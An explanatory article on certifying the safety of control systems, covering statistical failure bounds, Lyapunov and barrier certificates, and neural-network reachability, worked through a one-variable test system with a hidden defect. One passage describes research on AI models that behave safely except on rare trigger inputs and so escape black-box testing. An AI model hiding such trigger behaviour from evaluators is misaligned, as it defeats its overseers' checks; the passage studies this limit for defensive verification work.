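# Can safety be certified for a system whose internal dynamics are unknown?

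## The safety claim and what can be unknown

A safety certificate for an automatic system, such as an autopilot, a driverless car or a robot arm, is a reasoned guarantee that the system will stay out of dangerous states, either without exception or with a stated probability. An engineer can obtain one by writing equations for the system and proving from them that it never reaches a dangerous state. Alternatively, the engineer can run the system many times and infer from the results how often it fails.

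A proof needs equations, and good equations are often missing. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the models engineers have tend to be either simplified, and so incomplete, or too complex to use. Neural networks add a further difficulty, because nobody writes the rule that a trained network follows. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

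### Plant, policy and closed loop

Control engineers divide an automatic system into two parts. The plant is the physical or simulated system that something acts on, for instance a car on a road. The policy, or controller, is the rule that chooses an action from the observed state, and today it is often a neural network. The state is the list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, such as position and speed. If time moves in steps, then

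xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), with uₜ = π(xₜ).

Here xₜ is the state at step t, f is the equation of the plant, uₜ is the action, π is the policy, and wₜ is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. The plant and policy together form the closed loop, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance.

A run is one sequence of states from a starting state up to some time limit, which engineers call the horizon. The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter, and a run fails if it enters that set at any step. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a single failed run refutes a requirement to stay out of an unsafe set. A requirement that something good will eventually happen is harder to refute, since after any finite wait it might still happen.

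The failure probability, P_fail, is the chance that one run, drawn from a stated distribution of conditions, enters the unsafe set. It equals the average, over that distribution, of a score that is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it does not. P_fail means little without a stated distribution and time horizon. For example, in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive cruise control. They drew the starting conditions uniformly from a set identified as safe using a simplified model, and counted a collision only if it happened within 10 seconds.

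### A test system with a defect

A test system whose state is a single number, x, is enough to show most of the difficulties. The state is safe if it lies in the interval [−1, 1] and unsafe otherwise. In the sound version, the next state is always 0.5x, so a run that starts at 0.8 continues with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and shrinks towards zero.

The defective version follows the same rule except between 0.899999 and 0.900001, where the next state is 2, which is unsafe. If a run starts at a point drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], the probability that it starts in this interval is the interval's width, 0.000002, divided by 2, or one in a million. A run that starts outside the interval cannot enter it later, because after one step the state lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and stays there. The failure probability over any horizon of one step or more is therefore exactly 10⁻⁶ for the defective version and 0 for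 the sound one.

The test system can also be split into a plant, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ, and a policy, uₜ = −0.5xₜ. The defect could be in the policy, if it chooses the action 2 − xₜ near 0.9, or in the plant, if a fault moves the state to 2 whenever it is near 0.9. The closed loop behaves the same in both cases.

An average over starting states can hide a state from which failure is certain. The defective system fails once in a million runs on average, but it fails every time it starts from x = 0.9. For this reason, *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025), a software tool for certifying systems from recorded data, is designed to give a stricter guarantee, a lower bound on the probability of safety that holds from every starting state in a given set. For the defective system, the best such bound is zero.

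### Three claims that go by the name of safety

Someone who calls a system safe may be making any of these claims:

- No run ever fails, whatever the allowed start and whatever the disturbance.
- The failure probability is below p.
- With confidence 1−δ, the failure probability is below p.

The sound test system satisfies the claim that no run ever fails. The defective one does not, but its failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, which would be low enough for some uses. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) gives thresholds of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. A defect that causes one failure in a million runs would meet a limit of 10⁻⁴ per run but exceed a limit of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of a thousand.

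He et al. argue that developers of complex systems should try to prove that failure is improbable, rather than that no run ever fails. Proofs that cover every scenario take enormous computation for large AI models in varied environments, they argue, and tend to be so cautious that they reject safe systems. For some systems, absolute safety can't be proved because the disturbance can be any size, however improbable. There is then generally some chance of failure, and Casablanca et al. observe that the answer to whether such a system is safe is a probability rather than a yes or no.

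He and colleagues recommend statistical methods for proving the low failure probability. A result from random samples, however, always comes with a confidence level attached, which makes it a weaker claim than a bound derived from equations. Dietrich and colleagues write such a claim as a formula, which in the present notation reads

Pr(P_fail ≤ p) ≥ 1 − δ.

They describe guarantees of this kind as having two layers of probability. The inner probability, P_fail, is the chance that a run fails, which is fixed but unknown. The bound p is calculated from the test results, so it depends on which runs the tester draws. The outer probability, Pr, is taken over that draw.

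A tester makes 100 random runs of a system. If no run fails, the tester certifies that the failure probability is below 3%; otherwise, the tester issues no certificate. A system with a failure probability of exactly 3% passes with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, and a worse system is less likely to pass. The probability of a false certificate is therefore below 5% for any system, so the tester can attach 95% confidence to the certificate.

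A certified system does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose every system sent to this tester fails in exactly 3% of its runs. Of 1,000 tests, about 48 end without a failure and yield a certificate, and all of those certificates are false. The rule is still valid at 95% confidence because it led to error in only about 48 of the 1,000 tests. Finding the chance that a certified system meets the limit also requires knowing what sort of systems are sent for testing.

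Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, make the same point about confidence intervals in general: the 95% describes how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, and only if every assumption behind the calculation holds. The statistician Jerzy Neyman defined them that way in the 1930s, and as *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* explains, the percentage belongs to the procedure and there is no obvious way to carry it over to one particular interval. People carry it over all the same. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval. Only about 2% rejected all six, and experience made no real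 difference. (Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, but later surveys found similar trouble.)

### Four cases of knowledge

The safety claim a certifier can support depends on the information available. The certifier may be able to inspect both halves of the closed loop, only one, or neither.

| What the certifier has | What the certifier can work out | In the test system |
|---|---|---|
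| Plant and policy both given | The next state for a whole set of states at once | Both formulas, including any exception near 0.9 |
| Plant given, policy only queried | The next state wherever the certifier has queried the policy | The plant x + u, and the action u at the queried states |
| Policy given, plant unknown | The action everywhere, but the next state only where the plant has run | The rule for u, and a list of observed results |
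| Only runs observed | The recorded states | Sequences such as 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 |

A certifier who knows both the plant and the policy can look for a proof, for example using a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate. The way these functions change along the system's dynamics shows where runs can and cannot go. A car maker that has a good model of the car but buys the driving software without its code can usually only query the policy.

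The opposite arrangement, a known policy in an unknown plant, is common in robotics. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) addresses this case. The certifier has the policy, the unsafe set and a candidate barrier certificate, but can only execute the dynamics and observe the output. The certifier must then determine whether the candidate is correct and repair it if it is wrong.

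When the certifier can only observe runs of the system, the safety claims are narrower. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) considers a closed loop in which the system and its controller are both unknown, and the certifier measures safety at regular intervals. Its guarantee covers a finite number of steps, since a tester has to stop sampling at some point. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a guarantee for only one step. When neither the dynamics nor the distribution of the disturbances is known, stronger guarantees are generally infeasible unless the certifier already knows certain constants of the system.

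In the strict sense, a black box is a system that a tester can run and observe without using its equations or code. Corso and colleagues also include any system too complex to reason about explicitly. By their definition, a large neural network can be a black box even to the company that trained it and has all its files.

### Weights that everyone can read

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. All the weights can be public without anyone being able to say what the network computes with them.

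Even very small networks can be hard to understand fully. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, some of which only find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had put substantial effort into another with 432 weights, which gives the right answer 95.3% of the time, but still did not fully understand it.

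ARC sets a high standard for understanding, which partly explains this result. An explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its weights, and ARC compares this with the estimate that random sampling gives for the same amount of computation. Deduction works very well for a network with 10 weights, where a handful of operations gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 that sampling would need tens of thousands of trials to find. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) later beat sampling on much wider networks, but these were untrained networks with random weights.

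A system's accuracy can be proved without understanding how the system works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The crudest proof of a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, almost 17 million, and count the right answers. That took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, some 140 trillion, and gave the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average.

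The researchers then worked out how the networks do it (they give more weight to larger numbers and copy what they attend to) and used this knowledge to shorten the proof. One shorter version needed about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than the original, but proved an accuracy of only 95.3%. A version sixteen times shorter than that proved 70.2%. Wherever their understanding had gaps, the researchers had to assume the worst case, which lowered the accuracy they could prove.

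A proof requires equations that a computer can evaluate and enough computing time to cover every case. A system with a continuous state has infinitely many cases, so the computation has to handle whole intervals at once. This is easy for the sound test system, because halving maps the interval [−1, 1] into [−0.5, 0.5], so no run that starts in [−1, 1] ever leaves it. The certifier doesn't need to know why the designer chose 0.5.

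### Why the two versions look alike

Anyone who reads the equations of the defective version will immediately see the exception near 0.9, where the proof fails. But a tester who only runs the system will see exactly the same states from both versions for every start outside the defect. For example, the start 0.8999 leads to 0.44995 in both. The results show nothing unusual as the start approaches 0.9, so the tester has no clue where to look next. A series of 1,000 random starts would miss the defect about 99.9% of the time.

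To be sure of hitting a defect this narrow at an arbitrary location, a tester would need a grid of about a million evenly spaced starts, and would have to know the defect's width to choose the spacing. Trying round numbers would find the defect in this example only because it happens to be at 0.9.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a general form of this situation for AI models, in which an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on a set of trigger inputs that are rare in testing. Srivastava distinguishes between a passive evaluator, who draws inputs at random, an adaptive evaluator, who chooses each input based on earlier answers, and an evaluator who can inspect the model's parameters. On the test system, earlier answers give the adaptive evaluator little help in choosing the next input, because they are the same for both versions.

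Inputs that are rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a driverless car whose test data contain very little snow, sold to someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. A failure probability measured under one distribution of conditions may not hold under the operational distribution, which is the distribution of conditions the system meets in use. If the defective test system's starting points in daily use are spread evenly between 0.89 and 0.91, it fails once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often as in the tests. If the machinery sets every start to 0.9, the system fails on every run.

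## Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certifier who has equations for both the plant and the policy can prove facts about every run without calculating any individual run. They do this by finding one function of the state and showing that it changes in the right direction at every step. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in 1892 to prove that systems settle down. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie applied a similar idea to safety, using functions they called barrier certificates.

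### Lyapunov functions

Without a disturbance, the closed loop follows a single rule, xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ), where g(x) = f(x, π(x)). An equilibrium is a state x* that this rule leaves unchanged, such as zero in the test system. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number and satisfies these conditions:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other state.
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every state other than x*.

Energy is the classic example of a Lyapunov function. A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom, where its energy is lowest.

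The proof is easier with a slightly stronger third condition, V(g(x)) ≤ (1−κ)V(x) for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is then at most (1−κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so V shrinks towards zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on certifying neural controllers.

Suppose that V is continuous and that runs stay inside some closed, bounded region. Let m be the smallest value of V among the states there that are at least r from the equilibrium. Because V is zero only at x*, m is positive. Once V drops below m, the state must be within r of the equilibrium, and it stays there because V never rises. This holds for any positive r, however small, so the run converges to the equilibrium. A run that starts with V below m always stays within r of the equilibrium. Engineers call these two properties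 together asymptotic stability.

For the sound test system, V(x) = x² works. The next state is 0.5x, so V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, and κ is 0.75.

### Level sets as safe regions

The proof assumed a region that runs don't leave, and V can be used to define one. Li and colleagues take a box around the equilibrium and let S be the part of the box where V(x) < ρ, for some chosen level ρ. They then check that from every state in S, V falls as required and the next state is still in the box. The next state is therefore also in S, so a run that starts in S stays there forever, and it is safe if S contains no unsafe state. The check on the box is necessary because nobody has examined how V behaves outside it.

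This gives a partial certificate even for the defective test system. With ρ = 0.8, S contains the states between about −0.894 and 0.894, and the defect lies outside it. The certifier can prove that every run starting in S is safe, and S covers 89% of the starting points.

A stable system can still be unsafe, because it may pass through dangerous states on its way to the equilibrium. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) discusses a continuous-time system whose state variables x and y change at the rates −x + xy and −y. Every run converges to zero, which can be proved with the Lyapunov function log(1+x²) + y². But a positive x grows while y is above 1. A run that starts at x = 1 and y = 5 reaches x ≈ 10.9 before x starts to fall, so it enters the unsafe set if that set begins at x = 10. The Lyapunov function gives only a loose bound on x, since the level set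 through that starting point extends to x ≈ 380,000.

Conversely, a safe system may never converge. If the rule were xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ, a run starting at 0.8 would alternate between 0.8 and −0.8 forever, staying within [−1, 1].

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate needs no equilibrium. It is a function B of the state that, for some threshold λ, satisfies:

- B(x) ≤ λ for every state in the initial set.
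- B(x) > λ for every unsafe state.
- B(g(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state.

Safety follows because B(x₀) ≤ λ at the start and B never increases, so B(xₜ) ≤ λ at every later step. Every unsafe state has B above λ, so the run never reaches one.

The third condition is stronger than the proof needs. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) requires only that B never passes from below the threshold to above it, so B may rise and fall freely below the threshold. When time is continuous and the state can't jump, it can be enough to check the boundary where B equals the threshold, since a run has to cross it to leave the region below. In discrete time, a run can jump past the boundary from a state far below the threshold, so the certifier has to check every state in that region.

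For the sound test system, B(x) = x² with λ = 1 satisfies all the conditions. B is at most 1 on the initial set [−1, 1] and above 1 outside it. After each step, B(0.5x) = 0.25x², which is never more than x². The system is therefore safe for all time from every allowed starting point.

The defect breaks the third condition because, from the narrow interval around 0.9, the state jumps to 2 and B rises from about 0.81 to 4. A checker who has the equations finds this by treating the two branches of the rule separately. On the ordinary branch the condition becomes 0.25x² ≤ x², which always holds, but on the exceptional branch it becomes 4 ≤ x², which is false throughout the interval. Because the checker solves inequalities instead of trying out states, a defect a million times narrower would be just as easy to find with exact arithmetic.

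A guarantee of this kind depends on the equations being right for every state. If the defect is in the plant and the engineer's equation x + u leaves it out, the checker will confirm the certificate, but the real system will still fail from 0.9. Recorded runs are unlikely to reveal the mistake because so few start inside the defect. When the dynamics are unknown, nobody can check the third condition directly, so certificates built from data need a further assumption about what happens between the recorded states.

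### A barrier for random disturbances

A random disturbance can push B upwards at any step, so the certifier can usually bound only its average rise. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, give conditions for this case. B must never be negative. It must be at most η on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and its expected rise from any state must be at most c:

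E[B(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ = x] ≤ B(x) + c.

The probability of failure within T steps is then at most η + cT. We can prove this by stopping each run when it first enters the unsafe set, or at step T if it has not done so by then. B starts at or below η and rises by at most c per step on average, so its average value at the stopping point is at most η + cT. At that point, B is at least 1 in the runs that failed and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least the probability of failure.

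Suppose that each step of the sound test system also adds a random push, independent of earlier ones, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001. With B(x) = x², the expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.000001, so c = 0.000001. If runs start within 0.0316 of zero, η = 0.001. For T = 1000 steps the bound is

0.001 + 0.000001 × 1000 = 0.002.

The bound grows with the horizon and reaches 1, where it is useless, after 999,000 steps.

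If the pushes are normally distributed, 0.002 is far too pessimistic, because the state would have to drift hundreds of standard deviations to leave [−1, 1]. But the calculation used only the mean and variance of the pushes. The variance would be the same if every push were zero except about one in a million, which was slightly larger than 1 in either direction. A run from zero would then fail within 1000 steps with probability about 0.001. The bound for that run is also 0.001, since η is zero there, so it is almost exact for this disturbance. A certifier who estimated the variance from a few thousand recorded steps would probably have seen no such push and would have set c far too low.

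If c = 0, the bound is η for any horizon, even an infinite one. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) explains that this version relies on Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative quantity ever becomes large if its expected value never rises. Jagtap and colleagues point out that c = 0 assumes a stable system whose noise vanishes at the equilibrium. The noisy test system doesn't qualify, because when its state is at zero, a push moves it away, so x² rises on average there.

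*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) points out another assumption, which it calls strong: the state must never leave the set on which the certifier has checked the conditions. The noisy test system with x² meets this assumption because the inequality holds on the whole number line. But a certifier who checks the conditions only inside a bounded box cannot assume that the state will stay there under normally distributed noise.

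The bound also applies to the defective test system without noise, where only the start is random. Let B be 1 on the defect and on the unsafe set, and 0 everywhere else. B never increases along a run, so c = 0, and a run from x₀ fails with probability at most B(x₀). The average of this bound over uniform starts is 10⁻⁶, exactly the true failure probability. But the certifier had to know where the defect was to write down this B.

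### How certificates are found

Checking a certificate is a definite task, but finding one takes some search. An older method, sum-of-squares programming, searches for polynomial certificates. The certifier fixes the degree and leaves the coefficients open, so each condition requires a polynomial never to be negative. That is hard to decide in general, but a sum of squares is never negative, and a computer can search for such sums efficiently by convex optimisation. For the test system, with V(x) = ax² and a positive, V drops at each step by 0.75ax², which is the square of √(0.75a)·x.

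The method works only if the dynamics are polynomial or the certifier can convert them to polynomials, which excludes many neural policies. It can also miss valid certificates, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 10,626 in twenty.

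A neural network can replace the polynomial. The network takes a state x and outputs B(x), and training penalises it wherever it violates one of the conditions at a sampled state. A network that satisfies the conditions at every sample may still violate them in between, so a second program has to check the whole state space using the equations. If that program finds a violation, it returns the state where it occurred, the learner adds this counterexample to the training data, and the process repeats. Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive, but reports that it works on many different problems. FOSSIL is a software tool built around CEGIS.

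In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one such search in detail. Their system has two state variables and contains exponential and trigonometric terms, and their network had only four hidden nodes. They trained it on 1,000 sampled points. The checker was an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that there are none. It found that the first candidate was too high on part of the initial set and too low in a corner of the unsafe set. The researchers added 20 points near the counterexample and trained the network again, and the solver accepted the second candidate. (They had reconstructed the equations from a recorded run, on the assumption that they knew a list of terms that included all the real ones.)

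The loop is not guaranteed to end. On the defective test system, the learner might first propose x², and the checker would return 0.9. The next candidate must satisfy B(0.9) ≤ λ because 0.9 is an allowed start, B(2) > λ because 2 is unsafe, and B(2) ≤ B(0.9) because the system moves from 0.9 to 2. No function can satisfy all three conditions, so the loop continues until somebody stops it.

Li and colleagues also note that CEGIS often needs a specially designed starting network and that the result may be hard to verify. They prefer to train the network directly on the bounds that the verifier calculates. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS.

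In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose certificates as formulas. SMT solvers checked the conditions, and any they could not settle went to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In one example, runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a policy and a certificate whose boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The solvers quickly confirmed three of the four conditions but ran out of time on the last, which contains a cosine. The Lean proof of that condition succeeded on the third attempt.

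The system verified 81 of 105 test problems, compared with 63 when the language model had only one try. The guarantee comes from the check, so the model can make mistakes without undermining it, as long as the check is strict. Cao and colleagues also tested five earlier tools on the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle. The tools certified 19 by their own standards, which sometimes leave out the area around the equilibrium or allow a small numerical tolerance. Only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions. The tool based on sums of squares produced seven certificates, and three of them did.

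### Why a failed search proves nothing

Every safe system has a barrier certificate, a result Alavi and colleagues state as a theorem. For a system without disturbance, the proof is short. Let B be 0 on every state that some run from the initial set reaches and 1 on every other state. A reachable state leads only to reachable states, so B never rises along a run, and if the system is safe, every unsafe state has B = 1. This certificate is no help in practice, because writing it down requires knowing all the reachable states, which is already enough to tell whether the system is safe.

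In practice, a search covers only one family of functions, such as polynomials up to degree 6 or networks with four hidden nodes. If it finds nothing, the system may be unsafe, it may be safe with a certificate outside the family, or the search may have stopped too early. Samari and colleagues therefore warn that failure to find a certificate allows no conclusion about safety. A counterexample from the checker shows only that one candidate violates a condition at some state. The certifier still has to run the system from an allowed starting state to see whether it fails. The defective test system fails in one step when started from 0.9.

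Some families of functions contain no certificate even for simple systems. The system in which x changes at the rate −x + xy is stable, but its Lyapunov function contains a logarithm, and no polynomial or ratio of polynomials works. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) says no polynomial works because runs grow fast far from the equilibrium. It also cites a result that a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions if it converges exponentially fast near its equilibrium.

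Mathematicians had hoped that polynomial Lyapunov functions would always be enough to prove stability for homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree. In July 2026 Liu and Fitzsimmons published a counterexample in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*. They found it using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Pro and checked the proof in Lean. Their system has two variables and only cubic terms. If r is the distance from the equilibrium and θ the direction, then r changes at the rate r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ) and θ at the rate r². The state circles the equilibrium, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others, and each full circuit brings it closer.

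The function r²·exp(−5 sin 2θ) decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the system is stable. A polynomial Lyapunov function would have to vary with direction in a similar way, but Liu and Fitzsimmons show that no polynomial can vary strongly enough. A certain coefficient would have to equal 5/2, and it stays below 2 for polynomials of any degree. Searching polynomials of ever higher degree would therefore never produce a Lyapunov function, and someone who tried it might wrongly conclude that the system was unstable.

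### k-induction

A certifier can also make certificates easier to find by relaxing the conditions. The ordinary third condition rules out any function that rises even briefly along a run. A k-inductive barrier certificate may rise for a few steps, provided that it has come back down after k. In the version that Wooding and colleagues use, for some number ε ≥ 0:

- B(x) ≤ 0 on the initial set.
- B(x) > (k−1)ε on the unsafe set.
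- B rises by at most ε in one step, from any state where B(x) ≤ (k−1)ε.
- After k steps B is no higher than before, from any state where B(x) ≤ 0.

B is at most 0 at steps 0, k, 2k and so on. It rises by at most ε on each of the k−1 steps in between, so it never exceeds (k−1)ε and the run never reaches the unsafe set. When k = 1, these are the ordinary conditions.

Take a system with two variables in which (x, y) moves to (1.2y, 0.6x). Runs start within a distance of 1 from the origin, and states further away than 1.2 are unsafe. The natural candidate is B = x² + y² − 1, but it fails the ordinary conditions, since the point (0, 1) moves to (1.2, 0) and B rises from 0 to 0.44. Two steps, however, multiply both variables by 0.72, so B always falls over two steps. With k = 2 and ε = 0.44 the candidate proves safety. (When k is 2, the limit on the one-step rise has to hold only where B is at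 most 0.)

The ordinary certificate x² + 1.44y² − 1.44 also works here, but it is harder to guess. Every safe system without disturbance has an ordinary certificate, so k-induction doesn't make any more of them provably safe in principle. But it allows more functions to qualify as certificates, which makes a search more likely to succeed. The certificate that Wooding and colleagues found with k = 2 and ε = 0.1 fails the ordinary conditions in a tiny region near (0.639, −2). Across their simulations, the relaxed search also needed fewer rounds of retraining. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the idea to systems with random disturbances.

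The check is harder, however, because the last condition involves k successive applications of the rule g. If the policy is a neural network, the checker has to analyze k copies of it at once.

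## Reachable sets and the verification of neural networks

Unlike a proof by barrier certificate, reachability analysis doesn't depend on finding a suitable function. The certifier takes the set of allowed starting states and calculates where the closed loop can move them in one step, then repeats the calculation from the resulting states up to a chosen horizon. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set, no run fails within the horizon.

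When the policy is a neural network, calculating the reachable sets exactly is usually infeasible. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every reachable state but may also contain others. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set, and the proof is valid. If it does overlap, the certifier can't conclude anything yet, because the overlap may be a false alarm consisting entirely of states that the system never reaches.

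### A false alarm on the test system

The test system's policy, u = −0.5x, can be written as a very small neural network. Many networks are built from a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, the policy is the same as

u = −0.5(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)),

and the next state is x + u.

The simplest over-approximation is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. The computer computes new limits after each operation in the formula. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], their difference lies in [−1, 1], and u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding x gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. This interval overlaps the unsafe set, although the true next states all lie in [−0.5, 0.5].

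The error arises because the calculation treats x and u as unrelated. It allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, even though u is −0.5 whenever x is 1. The box grows by half at each step and reaches ±57.7 after ten steps, when the real state is within 0.001 of zero.

Splitting the starting interval at zero removes the false alarm. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so u lies in [−0.5, 0] and the next state in [−0.5, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the same reasoning puts the next state in [−1, 0.5]. Both intervals lie inside [−1, 1], so the system is safe for one step. It is also safe forever, because each next state is an allowed starting state, so the same argument applies at every later step.

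### Boxes, zonotopes and grids

With more than one variable, boxes have another weakness, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45° at each step, and the starting states form a square. The rotated square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. After eight steps the real set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide as the real set.

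A zonotope avoids this problem in this example. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, so it can be a tilted square or a many-sided shape with opposite sides parallel. Rotating, stretching or shearing a zonotope gives exactly another zonotope, so errors arise only where the system isn't linear. At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the tool encloses the bent graph in a sloping strip and adds a new segment for the strip's width. On the test system this gives [−0.75, 0.75] for the next state, which is still wider than the true range but narrow enough for a proof without splitting.

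Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe set. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest signed distance to the unsafe set that a run from that state reaches before the horizon under the most harmful disturbances. The value is zero or negative if the run enters the unsafe set. A partial differential equation describes how the values change as the horizon grows, and a computer solves it on a grid of states. The dangerous region can take any shape that the grid can resolve. The solution is approximate even at the grid points, whereas boxes and zonotopes are guaranteed to enclose the true set.

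The main disadvantage of a grid is its size, as a comparison of the storage for one set shows:

| Method | Numbers stored, 3 variables | Numbers stored, 12 variables | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 6 | 24 | Ignores how variables are related |
| Zonotope with 100 segments | 303 | 1,212 | Curved dynamics and ReLUs |
| Grid with 100 points per variable | 1 million | 10²⁴ | Spacing of the grid |

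*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares a grid method with a set-based tool, NNV 2.0, on a simulated rover. The rover has three state variables (two for position and one for heading), and its policy is a network with two hidden layers of 128 nodes. The rover must avoid a round obstacle even if it misjudges its position by up to half a metre in each direction. NNV 2.0 enclosed its result in a box at every step. The region it marked as dangerous was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds.

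NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). The difference in hardware makes the times hard to compare. The grid method is clearly practical with three variables but would be impossible with twelve. Lin and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find limits for the network's output at each grid point, which took 17 of the 27 seconds.

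### Linear bounds

α,β-CROWN gets tighter limits than interval arithmetic because it keeps x in the calculation as a symbol. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one below its graph and one above. Li and colleagues give the lines for an input z that lies between a negative number l and a positive number h:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

If z can only be positive or only be negative, no approximation is necessary, because ReLU(z) is then simply z or 0.

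In the test system, x and −x both range from −1 to 1, so the upper lines are 0.5x + 0.5 for ReLU(x) and 0.5 − 0.5x for ReLU(−x). The next state is x − 0.5ReLU(x) + 0.5ReLU(−x). To find an upper limit, the program replaces ReLU(x) with its lower line, because it has a minus sign in front, and ReLU(−x) with its upper line:

next state ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.5(0.5 − 0.5x) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

This is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the limit is 1, which is enough to prove safety. With α = 1 it is 0.5, which is exact. The lower limit is −0.5 by symmetry. The program adjusts the slopes α automatically to make the limits as tight as it can, which is why α is in its name.

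In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with lines until only the inputs remain. Li and colleagues compare the computation required to one backward pass of ordinary training. The program also has lines for sines, products and other functions, so a certifier can enter the plant, the policy and a certificate as a single formula.

### Branch-and-bound

If the limits are still too loose, the program divides the region in two and calculates new limits for each half. It sets aside every part that passes and keeps dividing the others. This method is called branch-and-bound. Splitting the test system's interval at zero was a small example of it. Smaller parts give tighter limits, partly because more ReLUs have inputs of known sign. Li and colleagues usually split the variable with the largest product of its range and its coefficient in the linear bound,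 since that variable contributes most to the looseness.

α,β-CROWN first looks for a counterexample by following the slope of the function towards a violation. On the defective test system this search would almost certainly fail, because the slope is the same everywhere outside the defect. Branch-and-bound would then succeed, provided that the equations include the defect. Any interval containing part of the defect has next states up to 2, so it can't pass and the program halves it. All the other intervals pass. After 20 halvings the intervals are narrower than the defect, so any interval that overlaps it has an endpoint inside it, and a single run from that endpoint confirms the failure. The program examines fewer than a hundred intervals, whereas a tester without the equations would need about a million starts.

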